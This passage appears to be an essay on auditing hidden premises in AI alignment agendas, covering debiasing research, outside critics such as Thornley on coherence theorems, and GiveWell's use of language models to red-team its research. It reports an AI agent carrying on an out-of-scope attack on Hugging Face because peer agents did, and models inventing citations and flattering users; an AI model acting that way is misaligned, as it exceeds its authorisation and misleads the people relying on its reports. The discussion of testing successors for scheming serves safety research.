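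Later results are less consistent. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people who had seen a supplier's high score put the likelihood of using it again at 74%, compared with 68% if they had also considered the opposite. The exercise made no clear difference to how they rated the supplier's service. It is also uncertain why the technique works when it does. Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, list increased uncertainty as one suggested mechanism. If that is right, the exercise could make a supporter less confident without teaching them anything about the premise.

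Galef's version has some indirect support. According to *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, people are less prone to the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take) when they estimate someone else's completion time. A supporter of the automation plan might therefore better predict when it will produce results by imagining that another laboratory is running it.

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tested something very close to the fifth step. They asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. Then 51 of the students guessed again. The other 50 had to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it had been too high or too low, and make a new estimate. Averaging the two estimates reduced the error by 4.1% for the students who had argued against themselves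 and by 0.3% for those who had only guessed again. Averaging a student's first estimate with that of another student chosen at random reduced it by 7.1%. Arguing against yourself therefore helped about half as much as asking somebody else, and it made 12 of the 50 students less accurate.

Averaging helps because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the true value is 100 and the guesses are 110 and 120, the average is 115, which is no better than picking one of the guesses at random. If they are 110 and 80, the average is 95, which is closer than either. The second guess therefore has to be wrong in a different way from the first. The automation plan's independence premise is the same requirement on a larger scale. An imagined outsider meets this requirement poorly because the same person supplies both opinions.

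Researchers dispute the size of the benefit. White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, pointed out that students who just guessed again repeated their first answer 20% of the time, while those who had argued against themselves almost never did. Herzog and Hertwig had used each student's median improvement across the questions, and repeated answers pulled this median towards zero because they count as no improvement. White and Antonakis instead compared each student's typical error before and after averaging, and found that it fell by 5.1 years in both groups, from about 131. Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, replied that the instructions were meant to get people to change their answers, but agreed that the advantage depends on the measure. The experiment is therefore good evidence for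 making two estimates, but much weaker evidence for making the second one as a critic.

In five experiments with 6,425 adults, Philippe Van de Calseyde and Emir Efendić asked people to make a second estimate as someone they often disagree with. *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates* (2022) reports that this made the average of the two estimates more accurate. But Fiechter (2024) reanalysed the data in *Drawing Generalizable Conclusions From Multilevel Models* and called the benefit illusory, because the original analysis had ignored how much the effect varied from question to question.

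*Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* (Van de Calseyde and Efendić, 2025) then reported three more experiments, with 2,884 people and far more questions, such as what percentage of the world's tea China produces. Half the participants simply guessed again, and the others answered as a friend whose views were very different from theirs. Only one of the three experiments showed an overall benefit from imagining the friend, and that benefit was uncertain. The results depended heavily on how far off the first guesses were.

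| Questions on which imagining the friend helped more than guessing again | Experiment 1a | Experiment 1b | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest questions | 11 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 5 of 15 |
| Hardest questions | 20 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 13 of 15 |

Herzog and Hertwig's arithmetic explains the pattern. If the two guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth, their average is closer to the truth than the first guess only when the second is less than three times as far off. Someone whose first guess is wrong by 30 percentage points can therefore gain from a second guess that misses by up to 90 in the other direction, but someone who was wrong by 2 points gains only if the second misses by less than 6. A wildly different opinion is likely to help people who are badly wrong and harm people who are nearly right.

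A supporter testing a premise does not know which of these applies. Van de Calseyde and Efendić suggest that people's confidence or response time might indicate it, but leave this to future research. In an article for Behavioral Scientist, they also warn about answers near the end of a scale. When they asked people what percentage of American adults own a cell phone (the correct answer is 95%), imagining a disagreeing friend made the average less accurate. The same could happen to a premise that deserves 95% confidence, since almost any imagined critic will lower the estimate.

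The newcomer in the procedure shares the supporter's goal because imagining a critic with different values can backfire. In *Perspective Taking and Self-Persuasion*, Catapano, Tormala and Rucker asked people to come up with arguments for a view they opposed. Across three experiments with 2,734 participants, those who took the perspective of someone who held the view became less open to it, apparently because they produced arguments that clashed with their own values. The effect was weaker if the imagined person shared their values. A supporter of the automation plan who imagines someone who thinks AI safety is a waste of money will probably produce arguments that are easy to dismiss, and may end up more attached to the plan.

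### Three objections

No outsider is neutral. Upbringing shapes the nonbeliever in Loftus's test too, and *The Outsider Test For Faith* (Loftus, 2007) lists a post called "Can Anyone Think Objectively?" among Loftus's writings on the subject. The best reply is that the outsider only needs different biases from yours, which is all that Longino's case for outside criticism requires. A statistician who distrusts every claim of independence and a manager who wants to count all ten papers are both biased, but a supporter who imagines them both has to work out which one is wrong.

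Insiders may still find it very hard to take the outsider's view. The Debunking Christianity post compares telling believers to take Loftus's test with telling alcoholics to stop drinking. It recommends starting with believers' reasons for rejecting other religions, because many have ignored those religions and never refuted them. Many researchers have probably treated rival agendas the same way. A supporter of the automation plan who can't say what is wrong with the alternatives doesn't yet have a standard to apply to the plan.

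Another objection is that the test favours the outsider's default view. Loftus asks for a "skeptical predisposition" before looking at the evidence, and Rauser (2010), in *Faith or skepticism on the christian delusion part 8*, says Loftus is convinced that believers who take the test will probably give up their faith. In alignment, an outsider who has never thought about superintelligence may find the whole field unnecessary, and a supporter who defers to this outsider has learned only what most people think. Unequal skepticism can also be justified. An Astral Codex Ten review of Galef's book notes that it is reasonable to believe a friend who reports a coyote in the Californian hills and to doubt one who reports a polar bear. To make the test fair, the supporter should therefore ask both what evidence would convince an outsider that the papers' errors are independent and what evidence the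 outsider has that they are not. If the supporter still has a reason to hold the two claims to different standards, that reason is itself a premise to write down.

The most serious limitation is that people can imagine only objections they already half know. The exercise can still help, because Bostrom was worried about people who have stopped looking for objections they could find. Supporters can also check how well they understand a critic by taking an ideological Turing test, in which people argue for a view they reject and its real supporters judge whether the arguments sound authentic. *The ideological turing test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) treats this as a measure of open-mindedness and perspective-taking. But the test requires real critics, and there is some evidence that their arguments are more useful than imagined ones. Herzog and Hertwig's students gained more from a stranger's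 guess than from arguing with themselves. *Enhancing misinformation correction* reports that giving people ready-made counter-arguments corrects false beliefs better than an older technique in which they write explanations for both sides. A supporter who has never come across correlated errors is unlikely to think of them by imagining a skeptic, and would have to hear about them from someone who has.

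## Convening critics from other disciplines

Whoever convenes critics from other disciplines has to decide whom to invite, how much to teach them and what to do with their criticism. No known study compares different ways of running such a panel on an alignment agenda. The closest evidence comes from research contests, grant review and a few cases in which critics challenged a premise of alignment research.

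### Which disciplines to invite

Working outside their own field can help people solve a problem. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 research problems that 26 firms had posted on InnoCentive, a website that offers cash prizes for solutions. In most cases the firms' own scientists had already tried and failed. Anyone could enter, and the firms judged the entries without knowing who had sent them. They found winning solutions to 49 of the problems. In a follow-up survey, 320 entrants, including 39 winners, rated how far the problem lay outside their expertise on a scale from 1 to 7. Each additional point raised the odds of winning by 3.3%.

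This effect is small and only marginally significant, and it weakened slightly further when Jeppesen and Lakhani excluded entries by teams. The entrants had also chosen their own problems, so the distant ones were people who thought they had something to contribute. Even so, most of them failed. About 240 people read the average problem in full, about ten submitted a solution, and most problems had no winner. Unlike a firm that can reach 80,000 scientists, someone who can invite only six critics needs to know in advance which ones will be useful.

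As Jeppesen and Lakhani point out, a new perspective has to be relevant as well as different. A convener can look for relevant critics in the disciplines an agenda has borrowed from, since their members can check whether it uses their ideas correctly. Another good source is any profession that regularly deals with the situation a premise describes. For the automation plan, the invitations might look like this:

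| What the plan takes for granted | Whom to invite | What they might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers can tell sound research from research that only looks sound | A forensic accountant | How do you check work by someone who knows what you check? |
| Errors in different papers are largely independent | An actuary | What single fault would make all ten papers wrong? |
| Safe measurements show how a more capable model will behave | A statistician who works on drug trials | How often have results like these failed to carry over? |
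| Someone will discover an overoptimistic assessment in time | An accident investigator | Who would see the first warning, and could they stop the work? |
| AI agents are like research staff | A sociologist of work | What do human staff do for each other that copies of one model can't? |

The contest also gives a weak reason to prefer specialists, because entrants who listed fewer scientific interests were somewhat more likely to win. Women were also more likely to win, which Jeppesen and Lakhani attribute to women's position at the margins of science, though only seven of the winners surveyed were women. A little-known specialist may therefore be a better choice than an eminent generalist.

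### How much they should know about alignment

Judging someone else's plan is a different task from solving a problem, and distance from the subject seems to make people worse at it. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) describe an experiment they ran in a real grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers, only some of whom worked on the disease in question, and randomly assigned each 15 of the 150 proposals to score from 1 to 10. Applicants and evaluators did not know each other's identities. Boudreau and colleagues measured distance by comparing the keywords of each proposal with those of the evaluator's publications.

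The evaluators closest to a proposal scored it about a point lower than the most distant ones did. Ranking the proposals by the closest evaluators' scores alone would have moved the average proposal by about 32 places. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts notice more of a proposal's problems. Nobody knows how good the proposals were, so the experts may have been too harsh. Still, a convener who expects distant critics to be tougher on an agenda than close ones may find them more lenient. The most novel proposals also received lower scores, and there was no sign that distant evaluators penalised them less. However, all the evaluators were medical researchers, and an anthropologist is much further from machine learning than any of them were from the proposals they read.

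The two studies are compatible if people far from a field are better at coming up with new ideas and people close to it are better at finding faults. An audit needs both abilities, to think of the premise and to check that the agenda depends on it. *Beyond feasibility filters* (2026), an experiment in which 354 evaluators assessed 101 designs for a NASA robotic arm, also supports a mixed panel. Specialists in a single field were good at screening out unworkable designs but overlooked improvements that drew on other fields. People from adjacent fields were more open but less rigorous. Those whose expertise spanned several fields saw more novelty without judging feasibility less strictly.

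The convener can keep critics from attacking views that nobody holds by giving them a short statement of the agenda that people in other fields can follow. InnoCentive's staff worked with each firm's scientists to write such statements in two or three pages, and an agenda's problem, method and story would fit in the same space. The convener should withhold any existing list of premises until the critics have written their own, because otherwise they will mostly comment on the existing list.

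At the other extreme, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) hosted a dozen academic philosophers for seven months in 2023. Critics with that much time can challenge technical claims, but they spend it among people who accept the premises being examined.

### Who pays, who publishes and who has to reply

An agenda's supporters know who is competent to judge it, but they may choose critics they expect to get along with, while a rival group may choose critics it expects to be hostile. CAIS ran its own fellowship, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that treats advanced AI as a source of serious risk, recommended a grant of $1,433,000 that mainly supported the fellowship. Several fellows later disputed arguments for AI risk, but a programme with this purpose and funder probably attracts few philosophers who think the whole danger is imaginary.

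An open prize would let critics select themselves. But contests work best when everyone can tell what counts as a solution, and a premise audit has no test as obvious as whether a chemical process works. The convener could offer the prize for a premise that the agenda needs but its supporters didn't list. Independent judges would have to settle disputes, because supporters could otherwise avoid paying by denying that the agenda needs the premise.

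Critics should write down their objections privately before they meet. Their errors are then more likely to be independent, unlike the errors in the ten papers by AI agents. A meeting is more useful afterwards, when an engineer can explain to a philosopher why an objection fails.

If the sponsor controls publication, it can bury an embarrassing report, but critics who publish alone may publish a misreading. The philosophers at CAIS posted drafts for feedback halfway through the fellowship, and several later published in academic journals. One planned outlet was a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety, which a fellow edited with Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS. It seems fairer to give critics the right to publish whatever they conclude, and supporters the right to point out factual errors first and to print a reply alongside.

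Longino's second condition, that a community take up criticism, is hard to meet if nobody has to respond. The convener should therefore name a supporter of the agenda to answer each objection in writing, saying whether the agenda needs the disputed premise and what evidence supports it. Forecasters who disagree about AI risk have gone further and tried an adversarial collaboration, in which both sides look for evidence that would settle their disagreement.

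### Thornley and the coherence theorems

The CAIS fellowship produced the clearest case of an outsider challenging a premise. Many alignment researchers expected advanced AI systems to maximise expected utility, which means acting as if they had put a number on every outcome and always chose the option with the highest average. Such systems would probably seek power and resist shutdown. One argument that advanced systems would maximise expected utility was based on "coherence theorems". These supposedly proved that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. According to this argument, an advanced system would avoid such strategies, so it would maximise expected utility.

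Elliott Thornley was a philosopher who had mostly worked on the moral importance of future generations. During the fellowship, he looked up the theorems that researchers had cited, and he argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that none of them supported the claim. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, states that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, and it doesn't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that agents whose beliefs break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but the arguments place no constraints on preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences satisfy completeness, one of the axioms in question.

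Completeness requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley's counterexample is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might prefer neither, and might still have no preference if a dollar were added to the egg. An indifferent person would take the egg with the dollar, so this person has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

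The usual argument against such gaps is that they can cost you money. Suppose you own the egg and a dollar. You don't prefer them to the album, so you might swap. You don't prefer the album to the egg alone either, so you might swap again and lose a dollar. Thornley replied that nothing forces you to make the second swap. You can keep the album by following the rule of never choosing anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. He showed that an agent can always follow this rule without acting against its preferences if it knows which trades are coming, can plan ahead and has strict preferences that don't form a cycle.

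In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) had already defended a version of the argument against the alignment researcher Rohin Shah and others. But that debate among insiders was about whether coherence makes an AI system pursue goals, and according to Thornley, nobody had challenged the claim that the theorems exist. He thought the error had survived for more than a decade even though anyone could have found it by looking up the citations. This is a good reason to invite people from the disciplines an agenda borrows from.

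One defender replied that it was strange to call this an error, since there obviously are theorems relevant to whether an agent is coherent. Thornley answered that he was using the term as earlier authors had. johnswentworth (2024) gave a more constructive reply in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, presenting a theorem for a simplified world in which every action has a fully predictable result. Another participant noted that such theorems assume complete preferences, which was the point in dispute.

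The dispute was partly about which results to call coherence theorems, but it also led to new research. Thornley later argued that incomplete preferences could make AI systems safer. An agent with a preferential gap between an early shutdown and a later one would have little reason to give up anything to delay it. On the forum where he posts as EJT, he now describes himself as working on AI alignment. It is less clear whether the people he criticised changed their research.

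### The Berkeley Model

The AI Objectives Institute, which studies how markets and other institutions shape AI, made a broader criticism. In an essay for the institute, Grietzer (2024) complained that people use "the alignment problem" for at least six different problems. They include preventing AI agents from taking over, getting AI to do assigned tasks reliably, and teaching AI what people value. Grietzer described a "Berkeley Model of Alignment", named after the work of a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, in the late 2010s, which treats teaching values as the key to all the rest. In Grietzer's view the model depends on three implicit premises:

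- Researchers can work out how to give an AI system values without first deciding which values to give it.
- The main obstacle to safety is teaching AI systems what people value.
- The commercial and political forces around AI development can stay in the background.

Grietzer objected to the second by observing that people treat their friends well without fully knowing what their friends care about, and that an AI system could understand human values without caring about them. The latter point came from the field's own literature on deceptive AI, so insiders already knew it. Grietzer also granted that the model had by then become less influential in technical research, though it still influenced discussions of strategy. Any reply from Berkeley is hard to find, and the follow-up Grietzer announced was another essay, on institutional design.

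The third premise is the most useful for auditing the automation plan, which similarly assumes that a developer would hold back a generation of agents that failed its safety assessment, even if competitors were about to release theirs. None of the six premises listed earlier covers this assumption. Grietzer also named a hidden assumption in the institute's own approach, that advanced AI will be at least minimally controllable, since otherwise companies couldn't make it serve their profits. A convener could ask every critic to name a hidden assumption in their own approach.

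### Critics of the whole project

Two papers from 2026 question alignment as a whole. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, drew on anthropology and philosophy to examine 94 papers about aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% of the papers never defined values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% relied on maximising utility. They concluded that the field has tacitly adopted an economist's picture of human nature.

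The way Smart and colleagues chose papers helps explain the last two percentages. They started from four influential papers, all closely tied to training models on human feedback, and considered only papers that cited them. This training typically works by collecting people's preferences and maximising a reward based on them, so the sample was bound to contain a lot of both. The sample also leaves out most of alignment research, including interpretability. The finding about definitions doesn't have this problem, but it depends on the readers' judgement, and pairs of readers agreed on that question only about 75% of the time.

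Some of the researchers also reject the premise that the critique attributes to the field. Smart and colleagues quote one of their four starting papers as saying that its method aligns a model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly the labellers and researchers, and not with any broader human values. But a company that advertises such a model as aligned with human values does rely on the premise, so the criticism may apply better to the marketing than to the research.

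In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), Gerrit Großmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence makes a more sweeping argument: that human values don't provide a single fixed target, that nobody could guarantee an AI system meets such a target in all conditions, and that aligned systems could still seriously harm society once they interact.

Part of the case for the second claim comes from theoretical computer science. Großmann cites a proof that, for sufficiently expressive systems, no procedure can decide in every case whether a system has a given alignment property. But "every case" includes the systems that are hardest to analyse. Similarly, no procedure can decide for every computer program whether it will ever stop, but a program that counts to ten and then quits clearly will. Developers need to know only about the system they are building, and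 they can try to build one that is easy to check. The proof doesn't show whether they can do this for a powerful system.

Großmann accepts that restricted systems may be easier to verify, and defends the argument as a reply to people who want general guarantees. The automation plan needs only a high enough probability that the next generation is not scheming, so it doesn't depend on a general guarantee. Großmann replies that rare failures add up. If a system fails once in a million uses, ten million uses will produce about ten failures. This is true, but its importance depends on whether people can repair the damage, which brings the argument back to the plan's sixth premise.

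The third claim is more useful, because it points to a premise that is not on the list. The plan's safety assessment tests whether a model is scheming, but the developers will deploy many copies that work together. They assume that individually safe agents are also safe as a group. Großmann cites an experiment in which organisations of several AI agents met business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. Another example is an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the evaluation organisation METR, one agent recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope but carried on, noting that its peers were doing it. These examples are suggestive at best, and Großmann concedes that none of the studies of groups showed that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The premise still belongs on the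 list, because if it is false, a favourable assessment is not enough reason to deploy the agents.

### Misreading the field or joining it

Thornley and Smart's team both objected to the field's reliance on utility theory, but Smart's team did so from further outside the field. Thornley disputed one axiom, precisely enough that a defender could answer with a theorem. Smart's team questioned a much more widely shared premise, that preferences can represent human values, but was less careful about who actually holds it. The main trade-off in choosing critics is that more distant critics can question more of what a field takes for granted but misread it more often.

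Training critics reduces the misreadings, but it may also lead them to share the field's premises. Thornley is probably more useful to alignment research after his work on incomplete preferences than he was as a visitor, but he can no longer serve as an outsider. Some programmes want outsiders to become insiders. PIBBSS brings in people from fields that study intelligent behaviour in natural systems, and its *Retrospective* on the 2023 fellowship describes the programme as "centrally a talent intervention". Fellows who hope to work in the field have little reason to question whether it should exist.

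A convener can try to get the benefits of both by collecting objections twice. The critics first write from the short statement alone. A supporter then corrects their factual mistakes, and they revise. A critic who drops an objection should write down which fact answered it. If they can't name one, the objection should stay on the list, because they may only have got used to the premise.

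## Prompting a language model to argue as a skeptical outsider

Visiting critics may get used to an agenda's premises, but a language model can begin every conversation with no memory of the last one. It also costs little and will play an actuary or an anthropologist on request. But its training data probably includes much of the published alignment research, so it may share the field's assumptions and repeat its familiar objections. The most detailed account of an organisation using models to criticise its own research comes from charity evaluation, which usually has far more data for checking objections than alignment does.

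### GiveWell's pilot

GiveWell researches global health programmes and directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year to the most cost-effective ones. It sometimes assigns people to red team this research, meaning to look for flaws in it, but it doesn't have enough staff to red team everything it funds. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes how it tried AI models instead, from May to September 2025.

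At first the researchers simply gave a model one of their published reports and asked for criticism. The model mostly repeated concerns that the report already discussed, made academic points with no bearing on cost-effectiveness, or exaggerated speculative problems. By trial and error, the researchers arrived at a longer process:

1. A model with a search tool wrote a 15- to 20-page summary of the academic literature.
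2. A researcher gave this summary to a model together with GiveWell's report and internal documents, such as grant approvals and transcripts of calls with experts.
3. The model listed 20 to 30 possible critiques without filtering them, checked whether each was already in the report, estimated how much it mattered, and kept the best 15.
4. GiveWell's researchers read the surviving critiques and picked out those worth investigating.

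The instructions also listed kinds of weakness to look for, such as poor evidence or difficulties in running the programme. GiveWell tested Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5 Pro, and found ChatGPT the most consistently useful. GiveWell applied the process to six areas.

| Area | Critiques | Worth pursuing | Of these, new to GiveWell | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorinating drinking water | about 15 | 4 | 1 | Floods make water murky, which weakens chlorine |
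| Treating acute malnutrition | about 25 | 2 | 1 | Some children would have gained weight without treatment |
| Syphilis screening in pregnancy | about 15 | 3 | 2 | Where syphilis is rare, more of the positive results are false |
| Malaria vaccines | about 15 | 2 | 1 | Local parasites may differ from the strain the vaccine targets |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | three runs, no total given | 3 | 0 | Families may use bed nets less |
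| Bed nets | about 15 | 3 | 1 | Better housing may explain part of the fall in malaria |

GiveWell estimated that about 85% of the critiques either misunderstood its work or were unlikely to affect its conclusions. The table is consistent with this estimate. In the five areas with a total, the researchers wanted to pursue 14 of about 85 critiques (16%), and only six of those were new to them.

But some of the six exposed a hidden premise. GiveWell had estimated the benefit of malnutrition treatment by comparing children's weight before and after. Weight fluctuates, and programmes admit children when they are at their worst, so some children would have improved without treatment (regression to the mean). GiveWell agreed that this had probably inflated its estimate, although the estimate also left out benefits such as antibiotics. In its syphilis model, GiveWell had also implicitly assumed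 that the tests its programmes used were as accurate as those in the studies it relied on. A language model can therefore find real premises that experienced researchers have missed.

GiveWell had already thought of the other 11 critiques but had not mentioned them in the documents it supplied, so it took them as a sign that models can find real problems. A reader of GiveWell's forum post about the pilot suggested that the model might have picked these critiques up from GiveWell's other writings online. GiveWell replied that it hadn't published them, but other people had written about some of them. For example, the World Health Organization's guidelines cover the harmful by-products of chlorination. In alignment, this kind of borrowing would be even harder to rule out, because researchers debate their agendas on public forums.

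The model also invented evidence. It raised the concern that free chlorine might discourage officials from investing in piped water, and cited focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that apparently never took place. It cited procurement alerts about penicillin that GiveWell could not find. It often claimed, without a solid basis, that a problem might reduce cost-effectiveness by 15–25%, and it criticised data that GiveWell doesn't use. Yet the concern about piped water was reasonable, and GiveWell plans to look into it, so a false citation doesn't necessarily make an objection wrong.

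The process took about 75 minutes per area: 15 to collect the documents and run the prompts, and an hour for the researchers to read the results. With 15 objections, the time spent on each useful one is

75 ÷ (15 × 0.15) = 75 ÷ 2.25 ≈ 33 minutes

By December 2025, GiveWell's informal impression was that newer models had raised the useful share to around 30%. The time per useful objection would then be

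75 ÷ (15 × 0.30) = 75 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 17 minutes

These figures include objections that GiveWell already knew about. The five areas with totals took 375 minutes and produced six new objections, or about one an hour. The figures also exclude the time needed to investigate an objection, which could be far longer. GiveWell has not rigorously compared the process with having a researcher spend the same time reading the literature. It thought the time was well spent in areas it had not researched much, but did not expect the results to change its grants substantially.

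### Premises that no literature disputes

GiveWell's researchers felt that the pilot helped most on the topics they had read least about. On syphilis, the model pointed them to studies they had not examined. On bed nets, which GiveWell has funded since 2014, it rarely raised anything they had not considered. The counts hardly reflect this difference, since each area produced three critiques worth pursuing and syphilis had only one more new critique than bed nets. The model was not much help on malaria vaccines either. GiveWell had done less work on them, but there was also less published research. The method seems to work best when the auditor has not studied a topic thoroughly but other people have.

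One commenter on the forum compared language models to a very good search engine. GiveWell largely agreed, and said the useful part of the process was searching the literature and looking for differences from its own reports. If the method works this way, it is badly suited to finding premises that a whole field shares, because a model that compares the agenda with the field's literature will find no difference.

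The malnutrition critique suggests a way around this. Regression to the mean is a standard idea in statistics, and one can see that it applies without a study of malnutrition. Likewise, a premise that nobody disputes in alignment may be a well-known source of trouble in another field. For example, the automation plan has an independence premise, but actuaries and reliability engineers have long worried about one cause producing many failures. An auditor could therefore adapt GiveWell's method by summarizing another discipline's literature instead of the agenda's own, and ask which of that discipline's standard warnings apply. GiveWell didn't try this, so its results don't show how well it would work.

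### A pipeline built in reply

GiveWell mentioned that it might later have several AI agents divide up the work. In *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem*, a reader argued that the pilot had failed mainly because GiveWell gave one model all the material at once, and built a pipeline of AI agents with six stages:

1. One agent splits the subject into separate questions.
2. Investigators, one for each question, propose objections without citing evidence.
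3. A verifier searches for evidence on each objection.
4. Another agent runs code on GiveWell's spreadsheet to see how far the objection would change the estimate.
5. Two agents argue over whether the objection is sound.
6. The last agent writes up what remains.

The first run, on water chlorination, cost about $30. The verifier passed 30 of 31 objections, and 28 of those survived the argument, so about 90% of the 31 counted as useful. The author later reported useful shares of 84% for water, 100% for bed nets and 82% for seasonal malaria medicine, and no invented citations in any of the three.

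These percentages are not comparable with GiveWell's 15%. In the pilot, researchers who knew the programmes decided which critiques were useful. The pipeline's percentage is the share of objections that passed filters its author had built, and the author conceded that a rate near 90% might mean the filters were too permissive. The 100% for bed nets is particularly hard to interpret, because a filter that rejects nothing doesn't separate good objections from bad ones.

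The comparison has other problems. The pipeline used Claude, while GiveWell had favoured ChatGPT, and a commenter asked how anyone could tell whether the architecture or the model had made the difference. The author answered that any decent model would have done as well, because what matters is how one frames the question. Running the same pipeline on the model from GiveWell's pilot would test this. The pipeline and the pilot also started from different points, because the pipeline had access to the critiques GiveWell had published from the pilot. Those critiques already included one of the pipeline's four most serious findings about water, that the parasite *Cryptosporidium* resists chlorine.

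Its most interesting result for a premise audit is a set of patterns that the author noticed in all three areas. GiveWell's calculations used fixed numbers for things that change over time, such as how many people keep using a product, and single averages for groups that differ widely. The calculations for the two malaria programmes also could not represent parasites or mosquitoes that adapt. The author acknowledged that several of these might be deliberate simplifications. Still, they are closer to hidden premises than overlooked studies are, and they became visible only when someone compared several analyses by the same organisation. An auditor could similarly run a model on three or four agendas from one laboratory and look for what the agendas have in common.

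GiveWell has since built its own multi-agent system, in which most agents play different critics and a few control quality. It told the pipeline's author that the new system performs better than the original process, but gave no figures. In a podcast recorded in August 2026, GiveWell said that an AI model was catching errors in its spreadsheets, but that using AI to find weaknesses in its research had had "more limited success".

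### Writing the prompt

GiveWell never tested the parts of its prompt separately, so it does not know which ones helped. The advice below is therefore based partly on GiveWell's experience and partly on reasoning about what could go wrong.

The model needs enough information about the agenda to avoid criticising something nobody proposes. The automation plan has no single official document to upload. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the researcher Ajeya Cotra observed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their safety plans that they expect to use AIs increasingly in their safety work as the AIs improve. A laboratory's own document would also contain its arguments for the plan, which could lead the model to adopt the same framing. A neutral summary of the problem, the method and the story is a better start. The auditor can supply the full documents afterwards to check whether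 they already address an objection.

The pipeline gave each investigator a file that described its question, the data and adjustments GiveWell already used, and what not to re-examine. This prevents a lot of irrelevant criticism, but it is risky in a premise audit because a supporter writing the file will naturally list as settled the assumptions an outsider should question. The file should describe what the plan does without saying which of its claims are settled.

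It also makes sense to hide who wrote the summary. Developers train models partly to please their users, so a model may go easy on a plan if the prompt shows that it is the user's own. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, worried that such training might make otherwise better models worse at judging arguments. They found that newer models generally judged better, so the problem may be modest, but leaving out a name is easy. Claiming that a rival wrote the plan would be a mistake, because a model trained to please might then exaggerate the plan's faults. The auditor should withhold their own probabilities too. In the system described in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an AI research agent similarly sends its five best questions to a critic model without its own scores or ranking, then decides which criticisms to accept.

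A description of the outsider should include more than a job title. *InnoEval* (2026), a system for judging research ideas, gives each of its simulated reviewers a background, a level of knowledge, a goal and a set of reviewing habits. These headings are useful, but the reviewers are all people who work in AI, such as professors, doctoral students and engineers. A generic reviewer is not much better for this purpose. In *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026), an agent playing an external reviewer looks for problems such as missing details of randomisation or inadequate data sharing, but a paper can have none of these problems and still rest on a false premise.

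Even a well-described expert persona may change the form of a model's criticism more than its substance. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026) compared human and model-written peer reviews and found that telling a model to act as an expert made its criticism more systematic and formally developed, but not uniformly more like a human's. Human reviewers more often commented on how a paper framed its subject. Many hidden premises lie in the framing, so the prompt should include a direct question about it.

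GiveWell asked for 20 to 30 critiques before any filtering, to encourage creativity. A long list seems sensible because a model's first few objections are likely to be the most familiar. But GiveWell also found that models were no help in filtering their own results, which is a reason not to let the model cut the list to 15. It could rank an unfamiliar premise as unimportant and discard it. If each objection is only two or three sentences long, a person can skim them all and ask for more detail on the promising ones.

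Finally, the model should look for objections first and evidence afterward. GiveWell got worse critiques when it asked for heavy citations at the start, and better ones when it asked for sources later in the same conversation. It thought the model had been given too many instructions at once, and expected newer models to handle them better. Even with better models, there is reason to separate the tasks, because a model that has to support every objection with a source will tend to leave out premises that nobody has studied, or invent a source for them.

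A prompt for the automation plan that follows this advice might be:

> Here is a plan for making AI systems safe. Developers will have AI agents take over AI safety research. Each generation of agents will help find out whether the next, more capable generation is secretly pursuing goals of its own. Developers will combine all the findings into one estimate of how likely that is. If the estimate is low enough, they will deploy the new generation, which will then help study its own successor. People will hand over more of the work each time. You are an actuary who has spent twenty years estimating the chance that many losses happen at once. You have never worked in AI. You want AI to be safe, and you neither gain nor lose if this plan goes ahead. List 25 claims that must be true for this plan to work but that the description does not state. Include claims you think are probably true, and at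 least five about how the plan frames the problem. For each claim, name the step that depends on it and explain what would happen if it were false, in three sentences at most. Do not cite studies, estimate probabilities or rank the claims. If you need to know something about the plan, ask instead of guessing.

The prompt requests claims instead of objections because a model asked for objections will focus on what seems false. But a hidden premise may well be true, and the supporters should still know they rely on it.

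An actuary makes this example too easy. Someone who estimates simultaneous losses for a living will obviously ask about correlated errors, so if the model came up with the independence premise, that would mostly show that the auditor already had it in mind. It would be more impressive if a simulated accident investigator or sociologist of work, in a separate conversation, came up with it too. Similarly, to get less obvious criticism, GiveWell asked the model what people in the communities it serves would say about why a programme won't work. For the automation plan, the equivalent would be to ask what the employee who has to review the agents' papers would say.

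To gather evidence, the auditor should open a new conversation, preferably with a different model, and paste in only the claims that passed the first reading. The prompt can ask for the best evidence for and against each claim, with a source for every factual statement. A person then has to open the sources. If the search finds nothing on a claim, the auditor should mark it as unexamined and keep it, because rejecting every claim without published support would discard the premises that no literature disputes.

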